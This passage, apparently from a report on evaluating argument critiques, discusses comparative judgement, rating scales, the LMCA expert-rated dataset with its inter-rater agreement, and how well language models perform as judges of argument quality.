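Advice on how many comparisons to collect varies widely. An earlier rule was 10 to 14 per item for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that 10 per item are generally enough, though they also recommend aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 per item based on simulations, but cautions that this figure partly depends on how many items were simulated and how much those items varied. Since each comparison involves two items, 100 critiques would need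 500 comparisons at 10 per item and 2,050 at 41 per item.

In 2012 Alastair Pollitt described *adaptive* comparative judgement, a way to use fewer comparisons. Software pairs items that earlier results have placed close together, since comparing an excellent essay with a very poor one provides little information. Supporters reported very high reliability. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic, and that random data can produce values above 0.8.

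Suppose, for example, that judges toss a coin for every verdict. Some critiques win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them with other early winners. They win only about half of these contests, but the model still rates them as strong because their opponents also have high scores. Random pairing would also have matched them with early losers, and winning only half of those contests would have lowered their scores. Adaptive pairing preserves their early lead, so the scores spread out even though the verdicts contain no information about quality.

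Real essays show the same effect. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, analyse 150 English exam essays that two panels of examiners had compared, one using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random pairs, yet the scores from random pairs agreed better with the pupils' results in other English assessments. When examiners compared every pair in a subset of the essays, the adaptive figure fell to 0.84.

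Even an accurate reliability figure shows only that repeating the exercise would give much the same order, not that the order is right. If every judge on a panel made Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia, the ranking would be very reliable but would have a worthless critique near the top.

### Comparing or rating

Comparing critiques of the same position shows only their relative strength, so the results cannot be used to compare them with critiques of another position. Mixing in a few critiques with known expert ratings would put the results on a common scale. Ratings avoid this problem, but raters may use a scale differently, and a coarse scale hides small differences. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs they had scored as equally helpful.

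Gienapp and colleagues argue that people judge arguments more reliably when they compare two at a time. They cite a project in which three experts rated arguments from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality. The experts' agreement was only 0.26 to 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate project, five crowdworkers compared each pair, and the best-ranked worker for the pair matched the final label 93.5% of the time. These figures are hard to compare because the first covers all three raters and the second covers only the best of five.

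Benton and Gallacher ran a more direct test, using marks that seventeen examiners had given to each of the 150 essays separately. For each random pair in the comparison study, they replaced the judge's verdict by counting whichever essay an examiner had given the higher mark as the winner. The resulting scores predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as the real comparisons did, so seeing two essays side by side had not improved the predictions. Comparative judgement did predict those results better than a single examiner's raw marks, but this was because it combined some 13 judgements per essay and because its statistical model removed differences in how severe the examiners were. Adjusting the single marks for severity removed almost half of this advantage.

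Comparing also saved no time. A comparison took 3.5 minutes and marking an essay took about 7, though the second figure is a rough estimate from a questionnaire. In total, the comparisons took as long as having three examiners mark every essay, but the scores were only as good as those from two. This is one study of one kind of school essay, and experienced examiners made the comparisons. Crowdworkers with no shared idea of what a score of 0.6 means might gain more from comparing.

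Wang and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. Agreement between their annotators' raw preferences was only moderate, at 0.49. It rose to 0.88, above the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, only after the researchers removed outlying judgements and the pairs on which annotators disagreed most or had no overall preference. Reward models trained on preferences performed about as well as those trained on ratings.

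Benton and Gallacher tested whether judges comparing essays use length as a shortcut, and found that long essays gained no more from comparison than from marking. Comparison does introduce a bias of its own, because one text has to come first. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Order may explain the gap, but the second answers may also have been better, since they got higher helpfulness scores more often, by a similar margin. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the problem. Analysts can also estimate the advantage of coming second and subtract it, as sports statisticians do with home advantage.

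Ratings are rarely independent of one another. Cooper and colleagues' raters normally see the critiques of one position one after another, so a rating of 0.6 may partly mean "better than the last one". In *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018) deliberately combined ratings with comparisons, and report that the hybrid was more accurate than either format alone and took much less of the annotators' time. Ratings adjusted for rater severity seem the better use of an expert's time when ranking critiques, with comparisons kept for those near the top whose ratings are too close to separate.

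### Ranking by attack and rebuttal

Another way to rank arguments needs no verdicts about which is better, only a list of which texts attack which. The *h-categoriser*, which Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter introduced in 2001, uses a single rule:

> strength = 1 / (1 + the sum of the attackers' strengths)

The critique about the mocking friends attacks the argument about promises, and the rebuttal that such friends also treat a man more coldly to his face attacks that critique. Nothing attacks the rebuttal, so its strength is 1. The critique has one attacker of strength 1, so its strength is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The argument has one attacker of strength 0.5, so its strength is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The critique about the sofa also attacks the argument, and nobody has replied to it. Its strength is 1, so it ranks above the critique about the friends, and adding it lowers the argument's strength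 to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.4.

The method also ranks Aunt Dahlia's critics correctly. Critique 1 has an obvious rebuttal and scores 0.5, while Critique 3 has none and scores 1. But this works only if someone writes rebuttals only where good ones exist. A generator told to rebut everything will also reply to Critique 3, and both critiques will then score 0.5. The rule assumes that every listed attack is a real attack, and that an unanswered attack is fully effective however silly it is. It also counts rewordings as separate attacks, so ten unanswered versions of the mocking-friends critique would lower the position's score to 1/11, or 0.09, although they contain a single objection.

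Under the h-categoriser, even a defeated critique weakens the position it attacks. In the chain above, the position ends at 0.67 even if the rebuttal completely refutes the critique. In Phan Minh Dung's earlier theory, from 1995, the rebuttal is accepted, the critique is rejected, and the position is as acceptable as if nobody had attacked it. For philosophical arguments, Dung's answer seems right when the rebuttal is decisive, and the h-categoriser's seems right when the rebuttal only raises doubts about the critique. The list of attacks does not show whether a rebuttal is decisive.

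A weighted version of the rule replaces the 1 in the numerator with a judge's rating of the argument on its own. Suppose Critiques 1 and 3 of Aunt Dahlia's argument both start at 1, and a judge rates the rebuttal of Critique 1 at 0.95 and the forced reply to Critique 3 at 0.1. Critique 1 then gets 1/1.95, or 0.51, and Critique 3 gets 1/1.1, or 0.91. This corrects the ranking, but it requires the judge that the method was supposed to avoid. Rebuttals are probably most useful when a judge reads them before giving a rating.

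### Measuring how wrong a ranking is

To test a ranking, researchers need to measure its distance from the experts'. Cooper and colleagues use the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. Take two critiques of the same position, *i* and *j*, to which the expert gives ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, with *r*ᵢ the higher. The judge's loss on this pair is

- 0 if the judge also rates *i* higher,
- *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if the judge rates *j* higher,
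- (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/2 if the judge rates them equally.

The error is the loss averaged over all pairs for each position, then over all positions. In Cooper and colleagues' example, an expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43. A judge who reverses them loses 0.02, and one who calls them equal loses 0.01. These losses are small because such a mistake matters little and may not be a mistake at all. Small differences between expert ratings are mostly noise.

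Without the weights, the measure is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is essentially *Kendall's rank correlation* in another form. If there are no ties, the correlation equals 1 minus twice that share. Like the weighted measure, *Pearson's correlation* takes the size of the gaps into account, but it uses the gaps in the judge's ratings as well as the expert's. In the following invented example, an expert rates three critiques 0.95, 0.45 and 0.43.

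| Judge's ratings | Share of pairs wrong | Weighted error | Kendall | Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |

The first judge swaps two critiques that are nearly equal, while the second puts a mediocre critique above an excellent one. Kendall's correlation is the same for both, but the weighted error is 25 times as large for the second. The third judge orders the critiques correctly but gets the distances between them wrong, which affects only Pearson's correlation.

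Cooper and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores how a judge uses the scale. With squared error, a judge with no understanding can do well by always guessing the typical rating. In 2025, only a few of the best models had a lower squared error on LMCA than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average rating, just over 0.3.

The weighted error is harder to interpret than a percentage. A judge who guesses gets an error of half the average gap between expert ratings, and on the 2025 dataset random ratings scored 0.173, so an error of 0.15 is close to chance. The measure also leaves out every position with a single critique. A gap counts the same wherever it occurs on the scale, so swapping critiques that deserve 0.1 and 0.4 adds as much error as swapping ones that deserve 0.6 and 0.9, although someone who reads only the top of the list would never notice the first mistake.

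## How experts rate and rank arguments

All the measures just described treat the experts' ratings as correct. The importance of a low error therefore depends on what the experts were judging and whether other qualified people would have given similar ratings.

### One position, three questions

One position in LMCA holds that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. It should use public-housing quotas, and if those fail, it should move households and pay them fair compensation. The reason is that where people live controls their access to schools, transport and credit. Here are three invented critiques:

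- The state can move money more easily than it can move families. If poor districts lack good schools, it can pay for good schools there, so nothing in the argument shows that anyone has to move.
- A widow has lived for forty years above the bakery her parents opened. One morning an official hands her a cheque and explains that the street has too many people like her.
- Some minority districts exist because banks refused loans elsewhere, and others because people wanted to live near their relatives. Anyone arguing about this policy should first find out which kind of district it would break up.

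A judge who asks which critique is logically strongest will probably pick the first, because it shows that the policy doesn't follow from the premises. If she asks which would convince the most readers, she may well pick the widow's story, though it contains hardly any argument. If she asks which would most help two opponents settle their dispute, the third is the strongest candidate, even though it barely weakens the position.

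Argumentation theorists distinguish logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. In the version Ocampo and colleagues use, an argument has logical quality if its premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion and are enough to establish it. Rhetorical quality is the power to persuade an audience, which depends on the author's credibility and on the argument's emotional appeal, clarity, fitting tone and sensible order. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps resolve a disagreement, which depends on whether the audience can accept it, whether it moves the discussion forward and whether it answers the obvious replies.

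Ocampo and colleagues point out that only one crowdworker judged each pair when Gienapp and colleagues collected comparisons on these three qualities, so we can't tell how often two workers would have agreed. The main quality check was to require workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier jobs.

### LMCA's seven ratings

LMCA's raters mostly answer one question, which is how far the critique refutes the position. They give seven scores from 0 to 1:

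| Rating | A score of 1 means | A score of 0 means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | The position collapses without the claims attacked | Losing those claims would cost the position nothing |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes those claims | It does not weaken them at all |
| Correctness | The critique contains no false claims | Every statement in it is false |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down the meaning | It is nearly impossible to tell what the critique means |
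| Dead weight | None of the text contributes to the criticism | All of it does |
| Single issue | The critique attacks one point | It attacks several independent points |
| Overall | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense |

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. A centrality of 0.4 means that completely refuting the attacked claims would refute 40% of the position. If the position is a single statement, a reader who fully believed it should then be 60% confident in it.

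Cooper and colleagues give an example in which X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough to make Z true. The position's conclusion is that Z is 75% likely. A critique that proves X false lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so the centrality of attacking X is about 1/3.

Strength works the same way for the attacked claims, and multiplying it by centrality gives the damage to the position as a whole. Suppose the critique only halves the probability of X, from 50% to 25%, so its strength is 0.5. The chance that X and Y are both false is then 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, which leaves Z at 62.5%. Z has lost a sixth of its original 75%, which is the centrality (1/3) times the strength (1/2).

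Multiplying the two scores is also practical because raters often can't say which one should be low. Suppose a critique claims that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a vital criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater takes the critique's target to be the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, and gives the critique a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another takes the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this criterion, and gives a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. Both products are 0.1. Cooper and colleagues found such cases so common that raters don't try to settle disagreements about either score alone. They kept both scores because the split helps them rate and understand each other's ratings.

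Four raters scored a real critique of approval voting, according to which the method forces voters to think strategically:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden are 0.27 apart on strength, but their products differ by less than 0.02 and their overall ratings are the same.

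The product of centrality and strength also stays the same if a critic adds bad objections to a good one. A critique that refutes a claim of centrality 0.4 has a strength of 1, so the product is 0.4. If it also attacks the rest of the position unsuccessfully, its centrality rises to 1 and its strength drops to 0.4. The failed attacks lower its correctness instead.

For the overall rating, raters start from the product and adjust it for insight, precision, errors and irrelevant text. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a rambling critique full of mistakes might get only 0.5.

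Under the instructions, raters give little credit for rhetoric. Pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism earns a strength of 0 against an argument for dualism, because an appeal to authority is not an argument about the issue itself. Complaining that a position fails to justify its claims, without naming a flaw, also earns a 0. "X is wrong" and "X may be wrong" get the same strength if the reasons given are the same. If a position is ambiguous, raters go mainly by the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest, so a critic may have to refute several versions of the position.

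The first housing critique should do well under these rules, and the third should get little credit however useful it is. The widow's story is harder to score because it is an *intuition pump*, a case built to provoke a reaction, and its strength depends on whether the rater has that reaction.

### How the experts worked

Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books, took 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and wrote 27 themselves. Others came from philosophy students' coursework, language models and existing datasets.

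Raters did not see where a critique came from, except in some of the earliest ratings. Even a short critique of a short position took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. When two raters gave very different scores, they discussed the case. A rater who had overlooked something, such as another way to read the position, could add a new rating and note the reason, but the original rating stayed in the dataset. Cooper also reviewed the ratings where she differed most from the best model judges.

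The paper is dated September 2025 but has been on arXiv only since July 2026. At that stage LMCA had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and 1,458 ratings. Only 279 of the positions had at least two critiques, which a test of ranking requires. The larger August 2026 version has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper and her colleagues report that she rated all but 16 of these critiques. Everyone else therefore supplied at most 695 ratings, so more than half of the critiques were rated only by her.

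### The validation test

To find out how similar other experts' ratings would be, Cooper and colleagues drew a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Finnveden the first 23. None of them saw the others' ratings at this stage. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, though the others usually did. The raters then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totalling 7 to 8 hours, and further in writing.

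The distance between two sets of ratings is a weighted average of their differences. The overall rating has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. If a critique is too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall rating count. Cooper's and Finnveden's ratings of the approval-voting critique are about 0.01 apart on this measure.

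The table shows how far the raters were from the group's average final rating. Each range runs from the closest rater to the most distant.

| | Critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

GPT-5, the best model judge in the paper, was 0.169 away on the full set. The experts also ordered the critiques similarly. Even before they talked, their weighted pairwise ranking errors against the final average were only 0.007 to 0.024. These errors are very uncertain with so few critiques, as Cooper and colleagues warn, but they suggest that much of the initial disagreement was about how high to score a critique and less about which was better.

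Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Some were substantive, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Large gaps in correctness ratings often arose because raters had guessed the share of true claims inaccurately.

Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. A gap of 0.3 is still large, since a critique rated 0.2 poses a small problem for the position and one rated 0.5 poses a significant problem. In the middle of the scale, from about 0.2 to 0.8, raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for a gap of this size. Near the ends, they could usually find a reason even for a gap as small as that between 0.01 and 0.1.

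Raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was. This result supports the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

### Where the experts still disagreed

Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another was about freedom. The position is that a lack of money does not make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because nobody becomes unfree unless someone else actively interferes. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can walk and neither could have prevented it, so it seems odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, Kastner and Nguyen 0.70, and Oesterheld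 0.78. On the group's distance measure, Cooper and Oesterheld are about 0.40 apart. The critique relies heavily on the comparison, so readers who see an obvious difference between the two cases will find it weak.

The third concerned the housing position. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even for the sake of equality. Raters gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed on how far the objection was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position already knows and accepts it. Someone who proposes to relocate families by force presumably knows that some of them will object, but she may never have considered whether the choice of a home is a right that equality cannot outweigh. If a second critique of this position deserved 0.4, the expert who gave 0.70 would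 rank the objection well above it, and the expert who gave 0.13 would rank it well below.

The rest of the dataset has the same kinds of problems. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld, and there was still debate about what its main conclusion was, so a critique of one of its early assumptions is central on some readings and marginal on others. Vague critiques are also hard to score, because a rater who knows a good objection can easily read it into a text that only hints at it. Cooper and colleagues find this especially common with critiques by language models, which sometimes contain a correct point, as if by accident, followed by sentences that show a lack of understanding of it.

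They think these cases support their view that context makes arguments easier to judge. If the housing position had included a statement that some loss of free choice is acceptable, the raters would have had less to disagree about.

### How non-specialists compare

People without special training often agree much less. In Alshomary and Wachsmuth's 2023 study, three freelancers from Upwork ranked the four systems. All three were proficient in English and had good records on the platform. They judged the counterarguments to 100 arguments by adequacy. An adequate counterargument had to be coherent, argumentative and clearly opposed to one of the argument's main points.

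The average Kendall correlation between annotators was 0.32. Four counters form six pairs, and two annotators ordered about two of those pairs differently on average. The study also gives a range of 0.32 to 0.43, which does not fit an average of 0.32, so the exact figure is doubtful. At least two of the three annotators agreed on the ranks in 78% of cases, which is less impressive than it sounds with only three annotators.

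The difference may not be due to expertise, because the studies also differed in other ways. The annotators had a short definition, while LMCA's raters had several pages of instructions, and the annotators had to rank every counter even if all four were incoherent. The models of the time wrote many counters that were bad in similar ways, which made them hard to rank consistently. The two studies also used different statistics. A fair comparison would give LMCA's critiques and instructions to people with no background in philosophy.

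### What the agreement is worth

The validation test provides some reassurance against the worry that LMCA largely records one person's judgement. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings on the test set before discussion, and the checked ratings were only 0.077 from the group's final average, compared with 0.123 for her first ratings. In the rest of the dataset, she rechecked mainly the cases where she and the best models disagreed most, so a typical rating that nobody else has checked is probably about as reliable as her first ratings.

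Checking only these cases also means that mistakes Cooper shares with the models are never reviewed, and that a model looks better than it is whenever she wrongly defers to it. She had the impression that seeing the models' verdicts helped little more than a second look alone. Cooper and colleagues said they would probably have more critiques rated or checked twice in later versions.

LMCA's developers estimate that the expert ratings are fairly noisy. The LMCA score that Epoch AI publishes is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Based on how much the experts agree, the developers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85. If each average rating is the sum of a correct value and independent noise, a correlation of 0.85 means that the correct values account for 0.85², or 72%, of the variation in the average ratings, and noise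 accounts for the other 28%. This noise estimate excludes errors that all the experts share, such as a common prejudice, because they would look like part of the correct value.

The four people who rated the whole test set may well share some intuitions, since they wrote the paper together and now work on the same team at Redwood Research. In their defence, they agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. They also tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, and they report that differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation. But a small group of colleagues is likely to have few differences in intuition. They concede that other raters might have produced different results. Ratings from a few philosophers with very different commitments, such as a Kantian and a Thomist, would show how much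 the results depend on who does the rating.

Discussion can also produce agreement because people give in to a confident colleague or simply want the meeting to end. Cooper and colleagues told raters not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, and kept the original ratings so that anyone with access to the data can see what changed. Ratings from before the meetings are better evidence. When Cooper reviewed her ratings a second time, before seeing anyone else's, they moved much closer to the eventual average. This is partly automatic, because that average includes her own final ratings. A direct comparison avoids this problem: on the 209 critiques that both she and Oesterheld had rated, his ratings differed from her first ones by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The two experts thus agreed with each other more closely than the best model agreed with Cooper. Conformity in the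 two meetings is unlikely to explain this, but years of working together could already have made them think alike.

Hiding the source of a critique helps only if raters can't guess it, and Cooper and colleagues admit that it is often obvious when a language model wrote the text. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the team are almost always strong. An expert who recognises a model's style may therefore expect a bad argument and read it less charitably. If all the experts do this, their ratings will agree but still be unfair. However, experts also give some human-written critiques very low ratings. In one batch described in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, people wrote 42 of the 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or lower.

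The same work provides indirect evidence about how style affects the ratings. A model trained on the experts' ratings stayed better at predicting them when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than the original phrasing. The ratings are therefore less likely to merely track wording, but this doesn't show that the experts were fair. A direct test would be to give the experts the same objection in a model's style and in a colleague's, then compare the scores.

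The distance measure itself makes agreement look somewhat better than it is. Agreement statistics usually subtract what chance would produce. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, from an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, gives the usual form:

> (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Two people who choose a number from 0 to 5 at random agree one time in six. If two raters using this scale agree 60% of the time, the corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or 0.52. LMCA's distance measure has no such correction. A fifth of its weight is on clarity, dead weight and single issue, and almost every rater in the examples above gave these 1, 0 and 1. The raters' agreement on which critiques are better is therefore more informative than the small distances between their scores.

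Agreement between raters, like the reliability of comparative judgements, does not show that the raters are right, since they may share a prejudice or a misreading. The Unjournal also makes this point, but adds that high agreement should still raise confidence that the scores measure something real. Detailed instructions can also produce agreement. If the instructions were to score critiques by length, all the raters would agree, but the scores would be useless.

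Qualified people can also find the same bad argument compelling. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the right answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show. Thousands of readers, including people with doctorates in mathematics, wrote to say she was wrong. A panel of those readers would have given top marks to the critique that only two doors are left, so the odds must be even. Anyone could settle the question by listing the cases or playing the game a few hundred times, but nobody can do that for the housing policy or the man without legs. The best substitute is a reason that other people can check, such as the point that reporting Aunt Dahlia's belief is different from sharing it. Few of LMCA's ratings come with comments, though, so an outsider who doubts a rating usually has to work out the reason for it herself.

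## Language models prompted to judge arguments

A prompted judge can give reasons for every rating, which LMCA's experts rarely did, and it can rate a thousand critiques in less time than an expert takes to rate a dozen. But its reasons may be poor, as Claude Opus 4's were about Aunt Dahlia, so someone has to check its ratings against the experts'.

### How a prompted judge works

In the basic prompt for their 2025 tests, Cooper and colleagues gave the model a position, one critique of it and the experts' instructions for the overall rating. They told the model to think step by step and then give a number from 0 to 1 in a fixed format that a program can read. Sorting the critiques of a position by these numbers gives a ranking.

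Asking the model to think first matters because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. If it gave the rating first, the rating couldn't depend on the reasons that followed, and the model would only be justifying a number it had already given.

Other judges compare two critiques in a single prompt and pick the better one. This can separate critiques that would both score 0.8 if rated individually. But it takes far more prompts, and a model may favour a critique because of its position, whether first or second. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the critiques swapped, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict.

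Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a score of 0.6 on one run and 0.8 on the next. Averaging the scores from several runs, or taking a majority vote on a comparison, reduces this noise. If a judge errs on 20% of comparisons and its errors are independent from run to run, the majority of three runs errs on only about 10%. Voting does not reduce errors that the judge repeats on every run, such as misunderstanding an argument in the same way each time.

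### Showing the judge rated examples

A judge's prompt can also include critiques of the same position that experts have already rated. Cooper and colleagues use this kind of prompt to score new model-written critiques.

The examples give the judge information that no general rubric can. Experts gave an average rating of 0.42 to the objection, against the housing position, that people have a right to choose where they live. A judge that sees this rating learns roughly how far they thought the objection was "priced in". It can then rate a critique that makes the same point with less argument, such as the widow's story, somewhat lower.

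Examples can also mislead the judge. Suppose a prompt shows Critique 3 of Aunt Dahlia's argument with its near-perfect ratings, then asks for a rating of Critique 1. The judge could use Critique 3's account of Premise 2 to work out what is wrong with Critique 1, but it might instead rate Critique 1 highly because the two texts begin alike.

The method also needs experts to rate some critiques of each position first, and rating three short ones takes about half an hour. That is little work if a generator has written a thousand critiques of one essay, but a lot if it has written two critiques of each of five hundred essays. Cooper and colleagues consider the method fairly accurate but give no error figure for it.

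### Results on LMCA

In their 2025 tests, Cooper and colleagues used the basic prompt, with no examples, and measured each model's weighted pairwise ranking error against Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs of critiques. The table shows some of the results, with dates taken from each model's version.

| Model | Version | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ratings | | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 |
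| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.152 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.099 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

If random ratings count as 50% wrong, GPT-5 got about 23% wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are around ±0.02, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the improvement since early 2024 is clear.

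The best models were still behind the experts. On the 52 critiques in the validation test, GPT-5's ranking error was 0.068, compared with at most 0.024 for the experts' first ratings, though the uncertainty on GPT-5's figure is as large as the figure itself. By the distance measure, Kastner's and Nguyen's ratings, like Oesterheld's, were closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5's were. Kastner's distance was 0.159, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5 on the same critiques, and Nguyen's was 0.151, compared with 0.211. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance.

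A model can rank critiques well but still use the rating scale badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 compared with 0.152), but its ratings were further from Cooper's (0.375 compared with 0.312). Gemini would be the better choice for ranking critiques of one essay, but its ratings would need adjusting before they could be used to judge whether any critique is good enough to worry about.

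Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without such a mode. Reasoning models did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and their error was only about 0.001 lower on average. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse with reasoning, as its error rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train these modes mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over. Another likely reason is that the basic prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the test compared two kinds of reasoning and can't show what happens without any. It also covers only models from 2025 and earlier.

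Judges' scores on LMCA may partly reflect skill at guessing who wrote a text rather than skill at judging arguments. Authorship is a strong clue to quality in the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues suspect it would not be difficult to guess. But they also deliberately included critiques that the best judges disagreed on or overrated, which makes the dataset harder for those judges than an ordinary pool of critiques would be.

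### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team published results for newer models as part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks. LMCA has a weight of 60%. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, has a weight of 20%, as does DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The index sets random guessing at 0, although Epoch AI notes that guessing on DTBench gets 40% of the answers right.

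Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues put the index's ceiling at around 91, based on their estimate of 85 for LMCA and 100 for each of the other two parts:

> 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5's overall score of 73.6 means it scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on the other two benchmarks.

The new scores are not comparable with the errors from 2025. The LMCA part of the index is Epoch AI's published correlation across all the arguments, while the ranking error compares only critiques of the same position. A judge that scored critiques only by whether their position had attracted mostly strong ones would get a positive correlation but would order the critiques of each position at random. The dataset had also grown, the ratings were now the experts' average instead of Cooper's alone, and every model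 ran at its highest effort setting.

Scores within the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues extrapolate loosely from this trend and expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. By then, models would match the expert ratings nearly as well as the noise in those ratings allows. LMCA could no longer show which of two excellent judges is better, and a judge would lose points for being right where the experts were wrong.

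General ability predicts these scores only roughly. Claude Fable 5 beats Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 here, even though Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5 refused.

### Twelve models comparing arguments in pairs

LMCA tests judges that rate one critique at a time. Ocampo and colleagues reported the largest test of pairwise verdicts on arguments in May 2026, using twelve open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. The models compared 13,952 pairs drawn from the 1,271 debate arguments that Gienapp and colleagues had collected. For each pair, a model chose the better argument or declared a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. It did so three times, and Ocampo and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the majority verdicts.

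Llama-70B did best when the prompt included three example pairs from the same debate topic: one where the first argument was clearly better, one where the second was, and one tie. Its ranking correlated with the ranking from human comparisons at 0.473 (Pearson), 0.477 (Spearman) and 0.327 (Kendall). The Kendall correlation means that the two rankings order about a third of argument pairs differently. Qwen2.5-72B did about as well without examples.

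Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B's individual verdicts and call it moderate agreement. Kappa corrects for chance, so random verdicts should score about zero. Here they score 0.286, and always answering "A" scores about 0.43, so the reported kappas are not on the usual scale. Llama-70B gave the same verdict as the human annotator in 53% of pairs, compared with 47% for always answering "A". If Llama-70B used the three possible answers about as often as the annotators did, an ordinary kappa would be roughly 0.2.

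This doesn't show that the models judge badly. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so many of the human verdicts may be careless, and even a perfect judge would often disagree with those. The rankings are a fairer test because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so some of the noise cancels out.

Examples did not help some of the smaller models. They raised Llama-70B's Pearson correlation from 0.442 to 0.473 but lowered Llama-8B's from 0.258 to 0.155. A third prompt listed detailed questions, such as whether the premises are enough to establish the conclusion, and told the model to reason about them internally. Llama-8B's correlation fell to 0.057 with this prompt. The models could output only their verdict, so the prompt was in effect a longer rubric, although Ocampo and colleagues call it chain-of-thought prompting. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether writing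 out the reasoning before the verdict helps.

### Tournaments run by models

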